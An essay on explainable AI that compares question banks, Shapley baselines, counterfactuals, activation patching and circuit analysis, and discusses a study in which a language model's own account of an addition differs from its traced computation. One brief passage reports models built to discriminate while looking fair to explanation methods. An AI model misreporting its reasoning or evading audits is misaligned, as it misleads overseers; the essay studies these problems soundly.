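Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, turned users' needs into a bank of questions. (This Miller is Sarah Miller, a designer at IBM.) They first listed the forms of explanation that existing techniques could produce. They then matched these to types of question that earlier researchers had collected from users of other software, and found that the techniques could answer two further types. Finally they added three types that ask for a description of the system. The result was nine categories:

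- how the system works overall;
- why it gave this prediction;
- why it didn't give another;
- what it would predict if something changed;
- what would have to change for a different prediction;
- what could change without affecting the prediction;
- what data the developers trained it on;
- what its output is;
- how well it performs.

Each category had a leading question and two or three further examples. Liao and her colleagues used the question bank in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, nearly all working on different products, and added questions that came up there. They needed the interviews because a bank that starts from existing techniques can miss questions that those techniques can't answer. For instance, the nine categories cover what data went into training, but not why training on those data produced a particular tendency. In a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design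 Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues proposed that designers collect users' questions before choosing techniques, and tried this on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by what someone could change with their help. Diagnostic-explanations identify what in the model led to a particular output, while Expectation-explanations describe what the model tends to do. Explication-explanations make an output understandable to the person who receives it. Role-explanations justify using the model for the job. Yao uses a medical prescription to show that a Role-explanation doesn't establish whether a model worked as its designers intended. We can find out whether someone was entitled to write the prescription by checking that she is a doctor. If the prescription was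 wrong, we can't learn from her licence whether she misjudged the case or had a faulty instrument.

Only two of Yao's four categories differ in what they explain about the model. An Explication-explanation can have the same explanandum as a Diagnostic-explanation and differ only in presenting the answer more clearly. A Role-explanation comes closest to answering whether the refusal was right, but it doesn't settle the question because it concerns the use of the model in general, and a chatbot may be well suited to its job and still be wrong to refuse this request.

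### Explaining the output and explaining the world

When an output makes a claim about the world, there is one more thing to explain, namely the fact that the claim is about. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It uses a simple score:

s = (ECG abnormal) + (troponin elevated) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − (clear non-cardiac cause)

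Each item in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if not, and a patient with a score of 2 or more sees the specialist. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged.

A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG has a score of 1.5 while the clinic waits for his blood test. The test shows elevated troponin, which raises the score to 2.5. A physician asks why the score now recommends a specialist, and a nurse answers that the ECG was abnormal and the troponin was elevated. She is right to leave out his age. If either result had been normal, the score would have been 1.5, too low for a recommendation, but if he had been younger, it would have been 2, which is enough. If the physician had asked why the score recommends a specialist now when it didn't an hour ago, the answer would have been the elevated troponin alone.

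But the troponin doesn't explain why the patient is ill. If a blocked artery has damaged his heart, the damage explains the high troponin, just as the crack in the radiator explained the puddle. The troponin is a cause of the recommendation and an effect of the illness. If the laboratory had reported a low value by mistake, the score would have fallen to 1.5, but his heart would have been no healthier.

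The output has an explanation even if the claim it suggests is false. Kidney disease can also raise troponin, so the patient may not be having a heart attack. If he isn't, "Why is he having a heart attack?" has a false presupposition, but "Why did the score recommend a specialist?" still has the same answer.

Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* makes the same distinction between finding what caused a prediction and using a model to look for causes in the world. In Räz's scheme, understanding the model means explaining F, M or O, while using the model to understand the world means explaining D or S. Understanding the world this way is harder, because a model can be accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with the subject. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular scanner, and a network learns to recognise that scanner's images. The scanner explains the network's predictions,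 which may often be correct, but it doesn't cause the patients' illnesses.

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) makes a related distinction for language models. It calls an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model arrived at its result, and *truthful* if it agrees with external facts or with the source text. If a network only recognised the scanner, then "The network recognised the scanner" is a faithful explanation of its output, while "The patient has a blocked artery" may be truthful but isn't faithful.

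Pafla and colleagues use the clinic for a different purpose. In their story, the staff later get a chatbot as well. When the physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable only if it gives people something stable that they can check and change as they work. They also object that many techniques treat the explanandum as fixed in advance, when what matters to the staff can change from moment to moment.

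That objection is fair against a technique that produces the same kind of chart whatever the staff ask, but not against the erotetic view, on which the physician's question changes with her purposes. Pafla and colleagues are also too quick to deny that the chatbot's recommendation can be explained. The staff could change only the troponin entry, then run the chatbot many times. This takes longer than adding up four numbers, but it would answer the physician's question.

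### Do theories of explanation apply to neural networks?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that philosophers of science need no new account of explanation for the outputs of neural networks. They held that four existing accounts apply to networks as they do to anything else in science: Hempel's deductive-nomological model, its statistical counterpart, Salmon's causal theory, and the *new mechanist* view, which explains a phenomenon by the organised activities of its parts.

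Their main argument is that making an explanation more complex does not make it less of an explanation. If a conclusion follows from a law and some conditions, it still follows when we replace the law with a thousand smaller ones that together imply it, although the explanation becomes harder to take in. To explain why a network put an image in a certain class, they would list all the weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the most probable class becomes the output. The class then follows by deduction.

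Páez replies that the claim that every network can be explained is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true account of what produced the output. He has three main objections to the deduction from the weights.

One objection is that a network's weights aren't laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and denied that a finite list of particular facts could be a law. The objection seems right, but Erasmus and his colleagues could count the weights among the particular conditions instead. The general premises would then be the rules by which each unit of the network combines its inputs. These rules are mathematical, so the argument would still be a valid deduction from true premises, though perhaps not from laws of nature.

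Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. That shows only that we can't infer the weights from the data. Developers keep the weights in a file, and anyone who has it can read them.

His remaining, more serious objection is that the effect of one input in a network usually depends on all the others, so even someone who could see every weight would not know how the features of an image led to its class. Erasmus and his colleagues would answer that this makes the explanation hard to understand, which they never denied.

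Whether a deduction from the weights is a good answer depends on the question. It answers how the network computed its output, though at very great length, but it is a poor answer to why the chatbot refused rather than helped. It contains every number that contributed to the refusal without identifying which ones made the difference, just as a complete account of the engine left Lipton not knowing why his car was smoking. For the clinic's score, we can find what made the difference by leaving out one item at a time and redoing the sum. For a network with billions of weights, finding it is most of the work of explaining the refusal.

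The other theories raise similar problems about the explanandum. When Erasmus and his colleagues apply Hempel's statistical model, they explain why the network's outputs are accurate, not why it gave a particular output. Páez objects that Hempel meant the model to explain individual facts. He also thinks talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because its units pass each other numbers, not physical quantities that could carry one of Salmon's marks. The electronics involve physical causes, but he sees no way to match them to the steps of the calculation.

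Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and aim for "understandable AI". On his view, people understand a system if they can use their knowledge of it successfully, for instance to predict how its output would change or to repair it. But we still have to say what they should understand. A developer may know how to stop a model from refusing harmless requests without knowing which word made it refuse the programmer's request.

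### Causes or mathematics?

Buijsman agrees with Páez that a machine learning system contains no causes, strictly speaking, but thinks we can still explain its outputs. Developers define such a system as a mathematical function. It is also software that can run on many computers, so it isn't identical to what happens on any one of them. He concludes that explaining its behaviour is more like explaining a mathematical fact than explaining why a radiator cracked.

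One account keeps most of Woodward's theory of explanation but leaves out causation. On this account, we explain an output by showing how it depends on the input, and we explain the function that produces the output by showing how that function depends on the training data and procedure. We can find out what the output would have been for a different input by applying the function to that input.

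Without causes, though, the direction of explanation becomes a problem again, as it was for the flagpole and its shadow. Programmers have tools that start from a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it, so we can reason from outputs to inputs as well as from inputs to outputs. But we wouldn't say that an applicant has a low income because a model rejected her.

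Buijsman's solution relies on the order in which programs run. Developers need the data before they can train the model, and the model needs an input before it can compute an output. Overwriting the output while the program is running doesn't change the input.

This gives the right direction, but it relies on what happens in a physical computer, where earlier steps cause later ones, as Buijsman accepts. This suggests that whether we need causes depends on the explanandum. "Why does this model refuse requests that contain 'kill'?" is about the function, and the answer is the same on every computer that runs it properly. "Why did the chatbot refuse my request on Tuesday?" is about an event on a particular machine. If a faulty memory chip had garbled the request, the chip would explain the refusal, rather than any fact about the function. Buijsman restricts his account to computers that run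 without bugs or faults.

Some questions about AI systems are purely mathematical. A theorem shows that, except in special cases, no system can meet three widely used statistical standards of fairness between groups all at once. For example, if more women than men carry a disease, any test that estimates a person's risk must violate at least one of the three. The theorem explains why developers who improve a system by one standard keep finding that it fails another. Buijsman points out that the order in which a program runs can't determine the direction of this explanation, because the theorem isn't about any particular program.

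### What one court required

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and CK asked for it.

The firm told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the administrative court in Vienna, the information she received, including a score, showed her to be a very good credit risk. So the firm had explained a result, but apparently not the one that lost her the contract. An expert advised the court that CK should receive at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.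 The expert also advised that the firm should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court answered that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must allow her to understand which of her data the firm used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's non-binding press release, adds that she must be able to understand how the firm used that data.

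The judgment also rules out answering with only a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or only a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The deduction that Erasmus and his colleagues describe would therefore fail, even if every line were true. The Court suggests that the Vienna court might instead accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This would tell CK why the firm gave her that rating rather than a better one.

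The Court held that if the firm's actual assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it must explain how it reached the actual one. An account of how such a score could have come about would not be enough. The firm also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court replied that a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria may not have a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

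The Court derived these requirements from the explanation's purpose. European law gives people the right to contest this kind of automated decision, and CK could hardly contest hers without knowing the reasons for it. The explanation doesn't have to settle whether the refusal was right, since she would raise that question when contesting it.

Räz warns that comparisons between inputs can narrow such a dispute too much. An applicant who learns only what she would have to change about herself may never ask whether the lender should be using a different model. But a comparison can also prompt that question. If CK learned that she would have got the contract with the same income but a different address, she could object that her address should not count at all.

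## Which question does each explanation method answer?

A lender scores loan applications with the formula

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments

where income is in thousands a year. It approves anyone who scores at least 65. An applicant with an income of 60 and two missed payments scores 50 + 30 − 20 = 60, so the lender turns her down.

This formula is simple enough that we can check any explanation of her score by hand. Many lenders use models that are too complicated for that, and researchers have developed general methods for explaining those models' outputs. We can apply these methods to the simple formula to see what she can learn from each one.

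### Shapley values

An *attribution method* divides a model's output, or a change in it, among the input features. Many attribution methods use *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. Suppose several players earn a joint payoff and want to share it fairly. Let them join the game one at a time, and credit each player with the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. This amount can depend on who has already joined, so we average it over every possible order:

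φᵢ = (1/N!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of player i, N is the number of players, and the sum runs over all N! orders. S is the set of players who join before i in a given order, and v(S) is the payoff they can earn without the others.

When we explain a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Features that have joined take the applicant's values, and those that haven't joined yet take theirs from the *baseline*, the reference input or population against which the method measures the output.

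Let the baseline be everyone who applied for a loan. Their average income is 50, they have missed three payments on average, and their average score is 45. Changing the income to 60 raises the score to 50, and then changing the missed payments to two raises it to 60. In the other order, the score goes from 45 to 55 and then to 60. Either way, income contributes +5 and missed payments contribute +10.

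The contributions add up to 15, the difference between 60 and 45. This is no accident. Every order starts at the baseline average and ends at the applicant's own output, so its steps must add up to the difference, and averaging over the orders doesn't change the total:

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

where f(x) is the output for the applicant, E[f(X)] is the baseline average and d is the number of features. As Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show, the contributions are especially simple when a model just adds up its terms and the features vary independently. Each is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean, so income contributes 0.5 × (60 − 50).

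Both contributions are positive, although the lender turned her down. Kumar and colleagues suggest reading Shapley values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" Here the question is why she scored 60 rather than 45, and the answer is that she earns more than the average applicant and has missed fewer payments. But the lender would also have refused someone with a score of 45, so this doesn't explain why it refused her rather than approving her.

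The baseline is now the applicants the lender approved, who have a mean income of 70, an average of 0.5 missed payments and a mean score of 80.

| Baseline | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +5 | +10 | Why 60 rather than 45? |
| Approved applicants | −5 | −15 | Why 60 rather than 80? |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows, but the signs have changed because the foil has changed.

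*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, since different baselines answer different questions, though some researchers regard it as a defect of attribution methods. On this view, researchers go wrong only if they don't state their baseline or if they present one set of contributions as the true one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a network that makes forecasts for a small chaotic system. When the baseline changes, the network and the method stay the same and "only the question differs". A list of contributions without its baseline is like the answer "because he was hungry" when we don't know whether someone asked why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear or why he ate it rather than eating nothing.

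### Which baseline does the applicant need?

The approved applicants are a better comparison for her than all applicants, but they still don't quite fit her question, because she needed 65, not 80. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend choosing the baseline to fit the contrast the questioner has in mind. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, apply this advice to people a model has rejected. They think such people usually want to know why the model rejected them but accepted similar applicants, so the paper uses those accepted applicants as the baseline.

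Suppose the approved applicants most like our applicant have a mean income of 62 and one missed payment each. Their average score is 71, and the contributions are −1 for income and −10 for missed payments. Income now contributes little because these people earn about as much as she does. This is what we would expect from Lipton's difference condition, since what she shares with them can't explain why she did worse.

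Albini and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets, using the 100 nearest accepted cases as the baseline. Its attributions were better than those from other baselines at pointing to changes that would reverse the decision. But the researchers devised this measure themselves, and it tests what they designed the method to do. A developer who wants to know how an applicant differs from the typical customer would still compare her with everyone.

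*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proposes a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change. Those features then contribute nothing, so she sees only what she could act on. This may help her but could mislead a regulator. If the lender also deducted points for age, a baseline of people her age would give age a contribution of zero, however large the deduction was. To find out whether the lender penalises older people, the regulator needs a baseline of younger people.

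An average over a group can also hide very different comparisons. Merrick and Taly show that each contribution relative to a group is the average of the contributions relative to its individual members. Suppose the baseline consists of two approved applicants who both score 75:

| Compared with | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (income 90, two missed payments) | −15 | 0 |
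| Ben (income 50, no missed payments) | +5 | −20 |
| Both, on average | −5 | −10 |

Of the two facts, only our applicant's income explains why she scored lower than Ann, and she has a higher income than Ben. The last row, however, suggests that both facts counted against her.

The mathematics of Shapley values doesn't determine which comparison to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers two ways of choosing reference applicants from those who passed, and points out that neither follows from the Shapley rule. The paper also treats related features as a block, so if the credit card block lowers an applicant's score, the explanation doesn't show whether she owed too much or had too low a limit. A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal must therefore also decide how detailed the reasons should be.

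### Two ways to leave a feature out

Even with a fixed population, we can leave out a feature in more than one way. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company that uses a model to decide whom to hire. Ten per cent of the applicants are women who don't lift well, forty per cent are men who don't lift well, and fifty per cent are men who do. The model recommends every man and no women, and its recommendations don't depend on lifting ability.

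We want to explain why the model recommends a man who lifts well. The model's output for him is 1 and the average is 0.9, so there is 0.1 to divide between his sex and his lifting. As originally defined, SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, attributes 0.05 to each. KernelSHAP, a common way of computing SHAP values, attributes 0.1 to his sex and nothing to his lifting.

The original definition fills in the missing features from people who share the features already known. No woman in this population lifts well, so once we know that someone does, we know that he is a man and that the model will recommend him. KernelSHAP fills in the missing features from the whole population, whatever the known ones are. Changing only his lifting never changes the output, so lifting gets no credit.

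In effect, the first method answers the evidence-seeking question of what would lead us to expect this recommendation. The man's lifting is evidence for the recommendation, just as the puddle under the car was evidence for the crack. The second method answers the question of what the model responded to. Someone who asks whether the firm discriminates against women needs the second answer, because the first method's equal split makes the model look half fair.

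The first method, which credits features for the evidence they provide, can be useful for a different audit. If a lender's model ignores race but uses postcodes that closely track it, this method can give race a contribution, whereas the other method will give it none.

Another weakness of the second method is that it feeds the model combinations of features that may not occur in real life, such as a woman in this population who lifts well. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on such artificial cases, so the explanations made the models look fair.

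Some outputs don't divide into shares. Suppose a model multiplies three features that vary independently around zero. For the values 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and the baseline average is 0. Each feature has a Shapley value of 20/3, whether its own value is 1 or 10. Kumar and colleagues regard this as uninformative. One could defend the equal split by saying that all three features were needed, but that seems an equally good reason to reject the question of how much of the output is due to each feature, which is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length.

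Shapley values also don't show people what to change. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-feature model with the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so x contributes +2. Any change to x would lower her score, though the positive contribution might lead her to think that a higher x would raise it.

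### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Researchers usually require the changed input to be close to the original and to be plausible. Our applicant could receive either of these:

- If you had missed one payment fewer, we would have approved the loan. (Her score would have been 70.)
- If your income had been 70, we would have approved the loan. (Her score would have been 65.)

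Both answer the question, "What difference would have been enough for the lender to approve her rather than refuse her?" The foil is the decision she wanted, not an average score. The European Court of Justice suggested this kind of answer for CK, the customer in Austria.

The attribution divides the 20-point gap between her score of 60 and the approved applicants' 80 into 15 points for missed payments and 5 for income. Her payment record accounts for three times as much of that gap as her income. But she needed only five of those points to be approved, so a change in either would have been enough.

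Incomes and missed payments have no common unit, so it isn't obvious which of the two counterfactuals is closer to the applicant's actual situation. The programmer has to choose a unit, and that choice determines which answer she sees first. The counterfactual about missed payments tells her something true about why the lender refused her, but it isn't advice, since she can't go back and make a payment on time.

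Buijsman (2022) argues in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* that a counterfactual explains an outcome only if it suggests a general rule. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" suggests that glass breaks above a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a much greater mass, the window would not have broken" may also be true, because the ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching the window, but it explains very little to anyone who doesn't work out the reason. Similarly, a classifier labels a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labels it correctly if the shovel is red or blue. We know that this small change corrects the label, but not when to expect such mistakes.

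Buijsman adds that people may infer the wrong rule. If our applicant hears only that an income of 70 would have been enough, she may think that the lender requires an income of 70. In fact, the formula gives

required income = 30 + 20 × missed payments

so someone with no missed payments needs only 30, while someone with three needs 90. If she works her way up to 70 but misses another payment on the way, the lender will refuse her again.

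I think Buijsman asks too much of a single counterfactual but is right about what it leaves out. A counterfactual can correctly answer why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, just as "only Smith had syphilis" can be a correct answer without a theory of paresis. It doesn't explain how the lender treats applicants in general; for that, she needs the rule. Neither the counterfactual nor the rule explains why the lender deducts ten points for a missed payment rather than five.

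### Activation patching

Attribution methods and counterfactuals compare different inputs. *Activation patching* changes the numbers inside a network while it is running. These numbers, its *activations*, pass from one component of the network to the next. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network reads the original text, and the researcher records all its activations.
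2. In the corrupt run, it reads a version that lacks the information of interest.
3. In the patched run, it reads one of the two texts again, but the researcher overwrites the activations of one component with those from the other run.

Researchers often use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". For the corrupt run, we can change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right continuation is "John". If we copy one component's activations from the corrupt run into the clean run and the model's output switches to "John", that component helps determine which name the model outputs.

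Researchers usually measure the effect using the *logits*, the scores that a network assigns to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between their words. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has 12, then "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John". A patch that lowers the difference from 3 to 0 makes the names equally probable.

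We can use this measure to study why the network predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name rather than a word like "the" or "his". Suppose a component raises the logits of all names by 5. Removing its contribution would lower the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so their difference would stay at 3. The next word in the corrupt sentence should also be a name, so this component probably has similar activations in both runs, and swapping them would change very little. To study why the network predicts a name, we could use a corrupt sentence that ends "John wanted to", where a verb should follow, and compare the total probability of names with that of verbs.

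The source of the replacement values is a kind of baseline, and it can change the result completely. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the other answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had during other questions about capitals, the lead hardly changed, because those values were nearly the same for every question. These neurons help explain why the model answers such questions as confidently as it does, but not why it says Paris for one and Stockholm for another.

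In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions. In one, the model had to identify the villain of *The Lion King*, Scar, by way of the main character, Simba. Yavuz patched this run by copying in the values of twelve neurons from a run in which the model only had to name the main character. Across three small models, such patches made the intermediate answer (here, "Simba") more probable than the right one in 28 of 32 questions, while patches to random neurons never did.

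The lead of "Scar" over "Simba" can shrink because "Scar" has become less probable, because "Simba" has become more probable, or both. These patches typically did both. But values copied from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the lead, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". The difference between two logits can't separate these effects, so Yavuz also reported how each logit changed.

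### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Even a successful patch doesn't show that the network needed those particular neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions where the patch worked, Yavuz found two non-overlapping sets among the twelve neurons, either of which could reverse the preference on its own.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one. They trained one network, with two inner layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues used two methods to try to find out how their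 network computed XOR.

First, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right outputs when the rest is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as steps of a logical calculation. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing those neurons and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

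When the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but usually left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But their test for a circuit checks which parts could do the job alone, and 85 different answers can all be true, just as several people may each be able to carry a suitcase. How the whole network does the job is a different question. The conflict is harder to dismiss with the second method, because it changes neurons in the working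 network, and two different algorithms still passed.

Studies of language models disagree about how much these differences matter. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but did the same job. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits compared in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, were not interchangeable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws the safest conclusion, that a circuit which reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one that does.

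Méloux and colleagues, citing van Fraassen among others, consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it serves a stated goal, such as predicting the network's behaviour or controlling it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly deny that there must be one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists may study cells or whole organs, depending on their purpose, and Williams and colleagues think researchers who want to detect deception may need to divide a network differently from those who want to control its outputs.

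This reply works if different explanations answer different questions, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed the question, and thousands of answers still passed their tests. A goal can reduce that number only if it adds a test that some of the answers fail. Predicting the XOR outputs adds no such test, since every perfect circuit predicts them. Predicting the effect of deleting a particular neuron from the whole network might add one, because a circuit that omits the neuron may wrongly imply that the deletion is harmless. If several explanations pass every test that matters for the goal, an engineer can use any of them, but we still can't say which one describes what the network does.

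Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think a network has a description that they call its *ur-explanation*. They hold that an explanation is faithful if its steps closely match the network's activations layer by layer, which rules out an algorithm that merely gives the same outputs. A complete list of the network's calculations would pass this test too, so they also want explanations to compress the calculations in a way that helps people understand them. How much to leave out then depends on what those people want to know.

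### What users learn from different explanations

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether explanations help people predict what a system will do. In 2009, Brian Lim and colleagues studied answers to "why" and "why not" questions. According to Buijsman, this study and a later one by Lim and Anind Dey (2013) found that people predicted a system's behaviour most accurately when they had seen the rules that explained why it gave its output or why it hadn't given a different one.

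Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples in a system that recommends insulin doses. Participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each recommendation were no better than those given no explanation at identifying the factor that mattered or predicting the system's advice. Others saw a rule, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk at most one unit of alcohol. They identified the factor more often but were no better at predicting the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to only one decision.

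Buijsman takes these results as evidence that people need general rules. The results support that for people who want to predict a system's behaviour. But prediction tests whether someone knows how the system works in general, which a single counterfactual doesn't explain. Our applicant could understand why the lender refused her and still fail to predict its decision about another applicant.

Even specialists can misread Shapley values. In a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020), many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw Shapley values for several individual decisions drew general conclusions that were typically wrong. In the loan example, someone who sees "+10" beside two missed payments might conclude that the lender rewards people for missing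 payments.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts on factual claims. These users want to know whether to believe the verdict, which is an evidence-seeking question. They could answer it correctly from the evidence alone, without learning anything about why the model reached that verdict.

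## Does a language model's own account of its answer explain it?

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer ask the chatbot. "Why did you say that?" can be a request for evidence that the answer is true, which is Hempel's evidence-seeking question. It can also be a question about what caused the output, such as which part of the prompt led to this answer rather than another, or about the steps the network took to compute it.

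The same reply can be a good answer to one why-question and a false answer to another. Suppose a chatbot is given a photograph of a mushroom and says the mushroom is poisonous. When asked why, it mentions the white gills and the ring on the stem. Those may be excellent reasons to avoid the mushroom, but they don't explain the chatbot's answer if the network responded only to the words "death cap" in the image's file name.

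### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The researchers then traced the computation through *features*, patterns of activity inside the network that often correspond to something a person can name. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum's rough size: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other determined the last digit: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for a sum that ends in 5, much as a child remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. Together, the routes give 95, the number nearest to 92 that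 ends in 5.

The last-digit feature also appeared when nobody had asked for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model predicted 1995 as the year, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998, so the feature helps set the last digit. This doesn't show that the model never carries, because 9 + 9 also gives a 1 to carry.

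The original sum provides better evidence. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the last digits, because it would be 8 without the carried 1. But when the researchers suppressed the last-digit route, the estimate near 92 was mostly unchanged.

We can now compare the two accounts on each question:

| Question | The model's account (carrying the 1) | The traced account (rough size and last digit) |
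|---|---|---|
| Why should I believe that the sum is 95? | It proves it. | It supports 95 if the estimate is off by less than 7. |
| Why 95 rather than 94? | The last digits are 6 and 9, not 6 and 8. | The same |
| How did the network compute it? | False | Right as far as it goes |

Both accounts give the same answer to the middle question, so a user can't discover the mistake by trying other numbers. If she changes 59 to 58, both accounts predict 94, and their predictions will match as long as the model adds correctly. The accounts differ only in how they describe the steps between the question and the answer.

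Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, where people carry the 1, but it learned to do sums through gradual adjustments to its weights, which produced whatever method worked. Nothing in training required the two to match.

### How far can we trust the tracing?

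The traced account is also somebody's account of the network, and the researchers reached it in several steps:

1. They trained a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features stand in for the original network's neurons. Only a few of these features are active at a time.
2. For each prompt, they filled the gaps between the two models with *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another.
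3. They drew a graph of which features influenced which, working back from the answer. They removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand.
4. They suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original network and checked whether its behaviour changed as the graph predicted.

The last step provides most of the evidence, because the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They regard effects on the answer as the best test. Their procedure guarantees that some effects inside the network will agree with the graph, so agreement in those cases is not evidence that the graph is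 right.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method treats attention as fixed, so it can't explain why the network drew on one word rather than another. A year later, *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for making such graphs, still had this limitation. The graphs also still contain error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs for the replacement model on 100 prompts. In the best design, features accounted for about 62% of the influence on the answer by a strict measure and 90% by one that gives partial credit.

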